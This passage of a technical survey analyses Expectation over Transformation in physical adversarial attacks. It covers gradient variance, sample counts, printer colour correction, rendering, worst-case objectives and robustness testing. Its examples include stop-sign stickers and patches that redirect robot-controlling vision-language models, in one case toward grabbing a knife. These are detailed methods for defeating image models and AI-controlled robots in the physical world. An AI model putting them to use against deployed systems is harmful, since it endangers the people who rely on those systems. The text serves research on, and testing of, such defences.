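The new loss averages the network's raw class scores, rather than its probabilities, over the sampled transformations, then subtracts the correct class's score from the highest wrong one. The modified gradients shift weight from signals that pass through the network's processing blocks to those that take the shortcuts around them. Earlier work had found that this helps an attack transfer from one network to another. Sitawarin and colleagues expected it to help here too, since each random draw in effect creates a slightly different network.

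Aggregated momentum keeps several running totals of past gradient signs, each fading at a different rate, and moves the image by their average. A total that keeps 90% of its value at each step depends mainly on the last ten or so steps, and one that keeps 99% depends mainly on the last hundred. With ten samples per step, the slower total combines about a thousand samples without extra sampling, although the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the image. This may be why momentum made the largest difference. The researchers also found that a single momentum term could work well but needed careful tuning.

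Sitawarin and colleagues compared losses and gradient modifications and found that the strongest attacks had the lowest gradient variance. They attribute the attacks' success to this low variance, but two of their own results don't fit that explanation very well.

The standard attack did not improve with more samples. After 200 steps, accuracy was 74.8% with five samples, 74.5% with ten and 76.1% with twenty. Going from five to twenty samples divides the variance of the gradient estimate by four, so noise can't have been the attack's main problem. With the new loss, the same increase lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.

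The difference may come from how each loss weights the views. In an untargeted attack, the standard loss gives each view a gradient roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. A view with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while a view with a probability of 0.2, which already fools the network, gets 0.8. The attack therefore concentrates on views in which it has already succeeded, and more samples only make the estimate of this weighted average more accurate. The new loss gives both views similar weight. Targeted EOT avoids this problem because its loss gives the most weight to views in which the attack is still failing, so the poor result for standard EOT may not apply to targeted patches.

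Using the same order of transformations for every sample in a step is harder to explain. Split the variance into a part between orders, $V_o$, and a part within each order, $V_w$. The squared error of the averaged gradient is then

$$\frac{V_o+V_w}{m}\quad\text{with independent orders, and}\quad V_o+\frac{V_w}{m}\quad\text{with a shared order}$$

Using the same transformation order for every sample in a step can't reduce the error in the estimate of the overall gradient, and usually increases it. The measured variance still fell from 0.97 to 0.94, because it covered only the spread among samples with the same order. Accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, so something other than a better estimate of the overall gradient must have helped the attack. Gradients from samples with the same order have matching signs more often, which may let each step make clear progress against one order before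 the next step uses another.

All the attacks in the table except standard EOT used a shared order, so the new loss and modified gradients don't account for all of the fall in accuracy from 70.8% to 51%. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the full attack left accuracy at 29.9%, compared with 33.8% for standard EOT.

### Sharing and reusing draws

Sharing part of a draw is also common in physical attacks, usually for practical reasons. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) makes patches against models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Each update averages eight draws, and each draw places the patch at one random position in four different images. This mimics a real sticker, which stays in place while the camera records several frames.

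Each update therefore uses 32 altered images but only eight positions. If position and image contribute separately to the variance, averaging divides the position part by 8 and the image part by 32. Giving each image its own position would reduce the noise further with almost no extra computation, because the number of passes through the model would stay the same. But the attack makes 14,000 updates, so it still samples 112,000 positions in total. It also uses Adam, an optimiser that reduces noise by keeping a running average of past gradients.

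When Athalye and colleagues optimised textures for 3D objects, they averaged the loss over batches of 40 poses. Each new pose required a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, leaving at least eight new poses per step. This reduced the rendering work, but the reused poses still needed a new pass through the network because the texture had changed.

Within a single step, averaging over 40 independently drawn poses reduces the gradient variance by a factor of 40, even if earlier steps used some of the same poses. But consecutive steps that share most of their poses also share most of their errors, so the noise cancels more slowly over time. If each step reuses exactly 32 poses from the previous step, 1,000 steps use 8,032 different poses instead of 40,000. In the long run, this gives no more variety than drawing only eight new poses per step.

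### Replacing the samples with one smoothed gradient

Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) avoid most of the sampling in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* by computing one gradient, for the untransformed image, and blurring it. If $T$ contains only small shifts, the attacker would normally find the gradient for each one by shifting the image, computing the gradient and shifting the result back. But if the network's gradient hardly changes when the image moves, the attacker can shift copies of the original gradient instead. Averaging these copies, weighted by the probabilities of the shifts, is the same as convolving the gradient with a grid of those probabilities.

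For rotation and scaling, the method converts the gradient to polar coordinates, blurs it there and converts it back. Polar coordinates describe each pixel by its angle and its distance from the centre, so rotating the image moves every pixel along the angle axis, and a slight change of scale is approximately a movement along the distance axis.

This removes sampling noise but introduces an approximation error. Xiang and colleagues show that the error is at most $c_1c_2$, where $c_1$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes with the image, and $c_2$ bounds the average distance between the transformed and original images. The bound is therefore useful only for small transformations.

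They nevertheless tested rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 20 pixels and scales from 0.5 to 1.5. Their best attack had an average success rate of 94.0% against Inception v3, compared with 77.9% for EOT. It took 566 seconds to make 1,000 images, while EOT took 56,580 seconds using 50 steps of 50 samples each.

The speed advantage is convincing, but the difference in success rates doesn't isolate the estimator's effect. The best attack combines the estimator with DIM, an older method that uses momentum and random resizing. On images rotated by 30 degrees, DIM succeeded 94.6% of the time alone and 95.3% with the estimator. EOT also succeeded on only 82.3% of untransformed images, compared with 100% for plain projected gradient descent, so EOT's settings may have been poor.

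The estimator's own effect is clearer when it is combined with projected gradient descent. At a rotation of 30 degrees, it raised success from 56.8% to 84.6%, about the same as EOT's 82.4%. When Xiang and colleagues also shifted the images by 20 pixels and halved their size, it raised success from 38.7% to 82.0%, while EOT reached 52.6%. When they enlarged the images by half instead, EOT did better, with 81.9% compared with 61.5% for the estimator.

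Blurring the gradient also makes the pattern smoother, which could help it survive shrinking even where the gradient estimate is inaccurate. In tests with printed photographs, the best attack reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 5.5 to 10.5%, depending on the setting, compared with 7.6 to 10.7% for a version that blurs only for shifts. Most of the benefit in print therefore didn't depend on the polar step.

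### Sample counts in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still disagree about how many samples are enough, partly because they attack very different models. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for measuring robustness, with and without EOT. On three robust classifiers, adding EOT typically changed the success rate by 0.1 percentage points or less, and did not always raise it.

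This is weak evidence about sampling because the classifiers weren't random. Every draw gives the same gradient, so averaging has no variance to reduce. The number of passes through the model also hardly changed, rising from 196 to 197 per image in one case, whereas averaging several samples would have multiplied it. The result supports leaving EOT out when testing a fixed model on fixed images, but not in a physical attack.

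Studies of random defences have found larger effects. *DRIFT* (2025) passes images through randomly chosen filters that the defender has trained to have different gradients. Raising the sample count from 5 to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack by 5.8 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so ten samples were too few.

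*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that its attack was much more successful with five samples than with one, but only marginally more successful with ten than with five. The study used five because its hardware lacked the memory to process the extra samples in parallel.

Ye and colleagues tested their defence against 20-step attacks with different numbers of samples. Without an additional filter that smooths the image, accuracy was 74.9% with 5 samples, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. Accuracy was still falling at 30 samples, which is unsurprising if the attack needs about a thousand to make the noise no larger than the signal, so these figures probably overstate the defence's robustness.

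With the filter, accuracy levelled off at around 80% after ten samples. A stronger attack might still have lowered it, because the standard attack of Sitawarin and colleagues also stopped improving with more samples, and a better attack then reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Ye and colleagues do have some further support for their result, since a gradient-free attack that averaged 20 random predictions for each of up to 5,000 queries left accuracy at 75.7%.

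All three of these defence studies increased the sample count without reducing the number of steps to compensate. They show that more computation helps, but not whether the attacker should use it for more samples or more steps.

Current patch attacks tend to use few samples. The optimisation behind the patches in *AdvScene* averages over eight transformed views per step, as does the attack on robot models. Eight may well be enough when the attack runs for thousands of steps, but physical studies rarely vary the sample count by itself.

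### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Averaging over more samples reduces random error in the gradient but not systematic error. Sitawarin and colleagues demonstrated this with an earlier defence, limited to transformations that have usable gradients. An EOT attack with exact gradients reduced the defence's accuracy to 26.1%. When small neural networks imitated most of the transformations and supplied the gradients instead, accuracy was 65.3%, partly because these networks could move information by only a few pixels and so couldn't imitate cropping. Ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient worked better than imitating them badly, and left accuracy at 41.3%.

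Even with a perfect estimate of the average gradient, the attacker is limited by having to use one pattern for every view. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured this effect for a defence that cleans images with a random diffusion process. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% after an attack with one sample per step and 59.3% after an attack with EOT. It fell to 23.7% when the researchers used the same random choices in the attack and the test. Some of the gap between 59.3% and 23.7% may come from limited sampling, but much of it comes from the attacker not knowing which random choices the defence will make.

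Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how much EOT could gain from more samples. Attacks optimised for two different sets of random choices had a correlation of only 0.08. In the linear model, an average over unlimited samples would then have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.08}$, or 0.29, with the best attack for any one set. EOT achieved 0.17, so more samples could help noticeably, but they could not bring the correlation anywhere near 1.

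A camera adds the problem of mismatch. Both 2022 studies, by Gao and colleagues and Sitawarin and colleagues, gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence's transformations, and the test images went through random draws from that same distribution. Physical attackers have to guess the distribution. If $\mu_T$ is the average gradient over the simulated conditions and $\mu_D$ the average over the real ones, the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat g$ based on $m$ samples is

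$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-\mu_D\rVert^2=\frac Vm+\lVert\mu_T-\mu_D\rVert^2$$

The sample count affects only the first term. Suppose $V$ is 3 and the squared difference between the two averages is 0.25. Twelve samples give a total error of 0.50, and 120 samples reduce it to 0.275 with ten times the computation. More samples cannot bring the error below 0.25, but a transformation distribution closer to the real conditions can.

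## Can the distribution be measured or learned instead of guessed?

An attacker can measure parts of the transformation distribution instead of guessing them. Photographs of the real object show how it looks from different positions, and a printed colour chart shows how a printer and camera change each colour. An attacker without such data can instead change the objective so that the result depends less on how often each condition occurs.

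### Optimising over photographs

The altered stop signs that Lu and colleagues tested on two detectors in October 2017 came from a method that uses photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different light. They then added synthetic variety with random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions. They argue that synthetic transformations alone can miss subtle physical effects. Their objective is

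$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $X^V$ is the mixture of photographs and synthetic variants, and $x_i$ is one image from it. The mask $M$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to chosen areas of the sign, and $T_i$ moves the perturbation to match the sign's position in that image. $J$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $y^*$, and $\mathrm{NPS}$ penalises colours that are hard to print.

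The sign, light and background in the photograph are real, but the sticker is simulated. Eykholt and colleagues give rotation as their example of what $T_i$ does. If $T_i$ adjusts only geometry, the sticker will be too bright on a sign photographed in shade. Hingun and colleagues later avoided this error by fitting the lighting of each sign.

The attack worked well on two sign classifiers that the researchers had built. Black and white stickers made the first classifier classify the sign as a 45 speed limit at all 15 camera positions. These ranged from 5 to 40 feet away, with steep angles only at 5 feet. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On the second classifier, it succeeded at 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames. Eykholt and colleagues did not make a version with synthetic changes alone, so these results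 don't show how much the photographs contributed.

A small, fixed set of photographs is easy to overfit. Suppose a sticker has 2,000 adjustable colour values and the attacker has 30 photographs. In a linear model, the photographs impose 30 conditions on 2,000 unknowns, which leaves a huge number of solutions. Many of these depend on incidental details of those pictures, such as a particular shadow or the exact position of the sign in the frame. Athalye and Sutskever's five fixed zooms failed for the same reason.

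Eykholt and colleagues found some evidence of this. In the main tests, they cropped each picture by hand to match the photographs used in the optimisation. When they cropped at random instead, targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second, even though the optimisation had included some random cropping. Some of the loss may have come from crops that were harder to attack. The target class had also led only narrowly in some close views, such as the one at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the first classifier gave it a probability of 0.37, compared with 0.31 for "stop". An attacker who wanted any error would have lost much less, because the classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the randomly cropped pictures.

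Holding back some photographs for testing would reveal overfitting, but it wouldn't correct the frequencies of the views. If someone takes five photographs from 5 feet and one from 40 feet, the optimisation gives the close view five times the weight, regardless of how often a passing car would record each view. Frames taken at regular intervals from a real drive would show both what each view looks like and how often it occurs.

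Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing many photographs of each object may be expensive or infeasible. They also see no clear way to extend the method to three-dimensional objects, because the attacker has to know which spot on the surface each pixel shows. Geometric alignment is enough to work this out for a flat sign, but a turtle requires a 3D model and the camera's position for every photograph.

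The projector method of Biton and colleagues avoids a fixed set of photographs, but the resulting pattern can still overfit to the one scene and camera position used.

### Correcting the printer or tolerating its errors

A 2016 attack on face recognition, which used printed eyeglass frames, measured the printer instead of guessing its errors. The researchers printed a palette, photographed it and recorded the colour that each request produced. To print a given colour, they then requested whichever one came out closest to it. The attack also introduced the penalty that Eykholt and colleagues use,

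$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

where $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set of printable ones. A colour in $P$ makes one factor of its product zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty and the map do different jobs: the penalty keeps the optimiser to colours that the printer can produce, while the map finds the request that produces them.

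Athalye and colleagues instead simulated random colour errors, because their prints varied. A map can fail in that case. For example, suppose a printer turns a requested grey value $c$ into $0.8c+0.1+e$, where $e$ is constant within a print but varies between −0.1 and 0.1 across prints.

Suppose an attacker wants a grey of 0.74 and measures a print for which $e$ happened to be 0.1. Using the resulting map, the attacker requests 0.675. If $e$ is −0.1 on the next print, that request comes out as 0.54, an error of 0.20. Requesting 0.74 without the map would have given 0.592, an error of 0.148. The map made the result worse because it included a correction for the first print's random error, which did not recur on the second.

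An attacker could combine the two approaches by printing the chart several times, using the average to correct the part of the error that is the same in every print, and simulating only the variation that remains. In the example, the averaged map gives 0.8 as the value to request, and no print is then off by more than 0.1.

### Learning what printing and photographing do

A colour map leaves out blur, noise and other changes between the file and the photograph. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that EOT can't cover every physical change, and describes methods that learn from pairs of digital and photographed images instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) details one such method, D2P. Its developers printed a large set of images, photographed them, and trained an image-translation network to turn the digital version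 into the photographed one. They then applied EOT to the network's output and tested the printed results every 15 degrees from −60 to 60.

Such a network can learn effects that nobody thought to list, but only if they appear in its training photographs. It must also give the optimiser accurate gradients, and Phan and colleagues found with camera processors that realistic output does not ensure this.

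Learning only the colours takes much less data. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) trained a network with 100 hidden nodes on a printed palette of 512 colours. For a new sticker, the network's prediction was closer to the photographed result than the digital original was. But the palette was photographed from 50 centimetres away in normal light, so the network had no data on how the colours change in other light.

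*TRAP* combines a colour network with measured geometry to attack models that control a robot arm and generate intermediate reasoning before acting. The colour network has two hidden layers of 16 nodes, or 387 adjustable numbers in all, and learns from a printed colour board photographed under the real conditions. A planar homography, the transformation that describes how a flat surface appears in perspective, then places the patch in the picture:

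$$s\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}=H\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

A point $(u,v)$ on the patch appears at $(x,y)$ in the picture, and $s$ is a scale factor. The matrix $H$ has nine entries, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't change the mapping, so there are only eight unknowns. Each known point gives two equations, so the patch's four corners are enough to determine $H$. This method suits a robot with fixed cameras above a flat table, but a camera on a moving car would need a new $H$ for every frame.

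The attack still uses EOT, but the random changes start from a measured view. In the physical tests, the user told the robot to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. A patch 20 centimetres square altered the model's reasoning in at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot completed the attacker's task in five. Larger patches, used as tablecloths with objects on top, succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and a less conspicuous design succeeded in 17 of 50.

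Example pictures show that the colour network makes the simulated patch look more like the printed one. *TRAP* reports no success rates without the network, so the network's contribution to the attack is unknown. The average success rate against the same robot model in simulation was 75.8%, but those tests used different tasks and the patches weren't designed to be inconspicuous.

Many of the physical failures had little to do with colour or perspective. Large arm movements changed the rest of the picture, making it unlike the scenes used in the optimisation. In other trials, the model treated the patch as the object it was supposed to pick up.

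Covering part of the patch also weakened the attack. In simulation, covering 10% of the patch at its edge reduced success against this model to 8.6%, and covering 10% at its centre reduced it to zero. *TRAP* suggests including such obstructions in the optimisation. Evidently, modelling printing and photography accurately doesn't make up for leaving out variation in the scene.

### Rendering the scene

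A homography describes a flat surface, so a curved object or a moving light needs a 3D renderer. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) lists neural rendering and EOT as ways to handle parts of image capture that have no usable gradient. It adds that modelling a modern camera exactly takes considerable effort and is usually infeasible.

In differentiable rendering, the attacker traces the gradient from the rendered picture back to the object's texture, as Athalye and colleagues did with $t(x)=Mx+b$, where $M$ maps the texture onto the picture and $b$ is the background. The same approach can include more realistic light. Let the diagonal matrix $S$ hold the amount of light that reaches the surface at each pixel, and let $h$ hold the highlights on a glossy surface. Then

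$$t(x)=SMx+h+b$$

This is still linear in the texture $x$. If $g$ is the loss gradient with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^{\top}Sg$. Glare therefore barely complicates the gradient calculation, except where it pushes a pixel past its maximum value.

Rendering doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. It helped Răduţoiu and colleagues with some target classes but not others, and Liang and colleagues had to correct for the sparse gradients from distant views.

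Even with a perfect renderer, the attacker has to decide how often each camera position and kind of light should occur, because the renderer only shows what a given view looks like.

### Asking for more than a good average

Suppose patch A succeeds in every bright frame and no dim ones, while patch B succeeds in 80% of both. If a share $q$ of the frames is bright, A's average success rate is $q$ and B's is 0.8, so A has the higher average only when more than 80% of the frames are bright. Across the two lighting conditions, A's worst-case success rate is 0 and B's is 0.8, so B has the higher worst-case rate whatever the value of $q$.

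An attacker who finds 170 bright frames among 200 independent ones would estimate $q$ at 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80 to 90%. A is probably better, but by at most 10 percentage points. If the weather changes and only half the frames are bright, A does 30 points worse than B. Choosing for the worst case protects against this kind of error, but loses a few points when the estimate is right.

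The best physical evidence for a worst-case objective comes from the camera tests by Wei and colleagues, in which searching for the worst settings worked much better than drawing them at random. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a simpler search. At each step, it sets each transformation to the strength at which the attack performs worst, instead of a random strength. Checking transformations one at a time takes less computation than searching all their combinations, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when two are applied together.

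Worst-case optimisation works poorly when the range includes a view at which no patch can work. If the example also included a viewing angle of 80 degrees, at which neither patch ever works, the worst case would be 0 for both patches and could not be used to choose between them. Every optimisation step would target that view, although no pattern can succeed there. With worst-case optimisation, the probabilities within the range no longer matter, but its limits matter more, because a single extreme view can determine the result.

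A weighted mixture is less drastic. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) groups the transformations into $K$ categories, such as rotation and brightness, and adjusts the weight of each one during the optimisation:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_i}\big[L(t(x+\delta))\big]$$

The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the loss $L$ is low when the attack succeeds. The method still averages within each category, so one extreme angle can't dominate the loss, but it gives harder categories more weight. Without another term in the formula, the maximum puts all the weight on the hardest category.

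Subtracting a penalty for unequal weights, such as $\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i(w_i-\frac1K)^2$, gives a compromise. With losses of 2.0 in dim light and 0.5 in bright light, and $\gamma=3$, dim frames get 75% of the weight. A larger $\gamma$ makes the weights more equal. The attacker no longer has to guess the weights, but has to choose $\gamma$ and the categories.

Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, reduced the mean and standard deviation, across rotations, of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. They argue that the mean can be low even if the classifier is still right in rare views. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of altered images and repeatedly combines and changes them, so it doesn't need gradients.

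Suzuki and colleagues tested the idea on one small picture of a frog. After the attack, the classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 5.9% at each of nine angles from −60 to 60 degrees. At two of those angles, it had already classified the unaltered picture as a cat. They didn't make an image using the mean alone, so the benefit of the second measure is unknown.

If each frame counts only as a success or a failure, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which depends only on the success rate $s$. Every patch with an 80% success rate then has a standard deviation of 0.4, whether its failures are scattered or all occur in dim light. The standard deviation adds information to the success rate only if it is calculated from probabilities, as Suzuki and colleagues did, or from success rates under different conditions.

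### Probabilistic guarantees

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the average with a threshold. They studied universal perturbations, each a single faint pattern that an attacker can add to any image, for example with a transparent sticker on a camera. The transformations change the pattern before it is added to the image. The robust success rate is the share of transformed patterns that change the classification of more than 60% of the test images.

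To estimate this share to within $\psi$ with a confidence of at least $1-\phi$, it is enough to test

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

independent transformations. Xu and Singh set both $\psi$ and $\phi$ to 0.05, which gives 738. For each batch of images, their method keeps adjusting the pattern until the estimated share reaches a chosen level. The table gives the robust success rate against Inception v3 in percent.

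| Transformations | Ordinary universal perturbation | Optimised for the average | New method | New method, same time as the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0 | 69.9 | 93.2 | 72.9 |
| Small shifts | 35.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Slight rotation, scaling and lighting changes | 22.3 | 85.4 | 96.1 | 86.3 |
| Rotation, shift, shear, scaling and lighting changes | 0.0 | 63.1 | 86.4 | 72.0 |

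For the combination in the bottom row, the new method beats the average method by 23.3 percentage points, but by only 8.9 when both get the same computing time. Extra time doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the average method's success rate levelled off when it ran for longer. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, which optimises for the pass mark that the table measures.

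Xu and Singh claim the guarantee for random noise but not for rotation or the other changes in the table. It also covers only the distribution the attacker draws transformations from. Repeated checks weaken it. If an attacker makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a large error, the chance of at least one such error is 64%. Testing the finished pattern once on new draws avoids that problem.

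The same formula applies to photographs of a finished object, in which case the guarantee covers real conditions. An attacker with 738 independent photographs, taken at random from the views that matter, could estimate the real success rate to within 5 percentage points. With 100 photographs, the margin is about 14 points.

Xu and Singh also tested patterns under transformations left out of the optimisation. They optimised one pattern with the combination in the bottom row of the previous table, another with only simulated fog, and a third with PRIME, an existing set of random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. The new table again gives robust success rates in percent.

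| Optimised for | Tested on the combination | Tested on fog | Tested on JPEG compression | Tested on glass-like blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The combination | 86.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| PRIME | 58.3 | 78.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 |

The pattern optimised over the broad set was never the best on a transformation that another pattern had been optimised for, but it avoided the worst failures. If real conditions mix the combination with JPEG compression, the specialised pattern has the higher average only when the combination makes up more than 56% of cases. An attacker who knows the conditions should optimise for them, while one who doesn't may do better with a broad set. These are digital tests of faint patterns, and Xu and Singh had no equipment to print them as transparent stickers, so the result may not carry over to printed patches.

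### Testing defences

People who attack a system to measure its robustness choose conditions twice: once to optimise the attack and once to test it. Let $S_D(\delta)$ be the success rate of a pattern $\delta$ under the test conditions $D$, and let $\delta_T$ be the pattern optimised for the distribution $T$. Then

$$S_D(\delta_T)\le\max_{\delta}S_D(\delta)$$

where the maximum is over all the patterns that the attacker is allowed to use. If the test conditions are realistic, a poor choice of $T$ can only make the system look safer than it is. The fog pattern is an extreme case. A tester who tried only that pattern on the combined changes would report a success rate of 0.1%, although another pattern succeeded 86.4% of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by optimising attacks for several distributions and reporting the highest success rate.

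Unrealistic test conditions can make a system look weaker or safer than it is. It looks weaker if the patches are larger, brighter or closer to the camera than an attacker could manage, as happened with the drawn signs in the tests by Hingun and colleagues, and safer if the views are too difficult for the attack.

The choice of distribution can also change which defence looks better. Suppose attacks on defence X succeed in 10% of bright frames and 60% of dim ones, while attacks on defence Y succeed in 30% of both. With equal numbers of bright and dim frames, X fails 35% of the time and looks worse than Y. If 90% of the frames are bright, X fails 15% of the time and looks better. Reporting the success rate separately for each condition lets readers apply the frequencies they expect.

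When a defence transforms each image at random, a tester can use the defender's own distribution. Athalye and colleagues conclude that such defences are not secure, and Eykholt and colleagues warn against relying on physical sources of noise for protection.

Training a model against one distribution can also mislead. Xu and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on their robust perturbations, using the combined transformations. This reduced the attack's robust success rate to 0.4% while keeping accuracy on unaltered images at 90.1%. Standard adversarial training, which uses stronger attacks made for each image, reduced the rate to 0.2% but left accuracy at 83.5%. The new training seems to offer the better tradeoff only against universal perturbations. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image, or whose perturbation undergoes other transformations, might succeed much more often.
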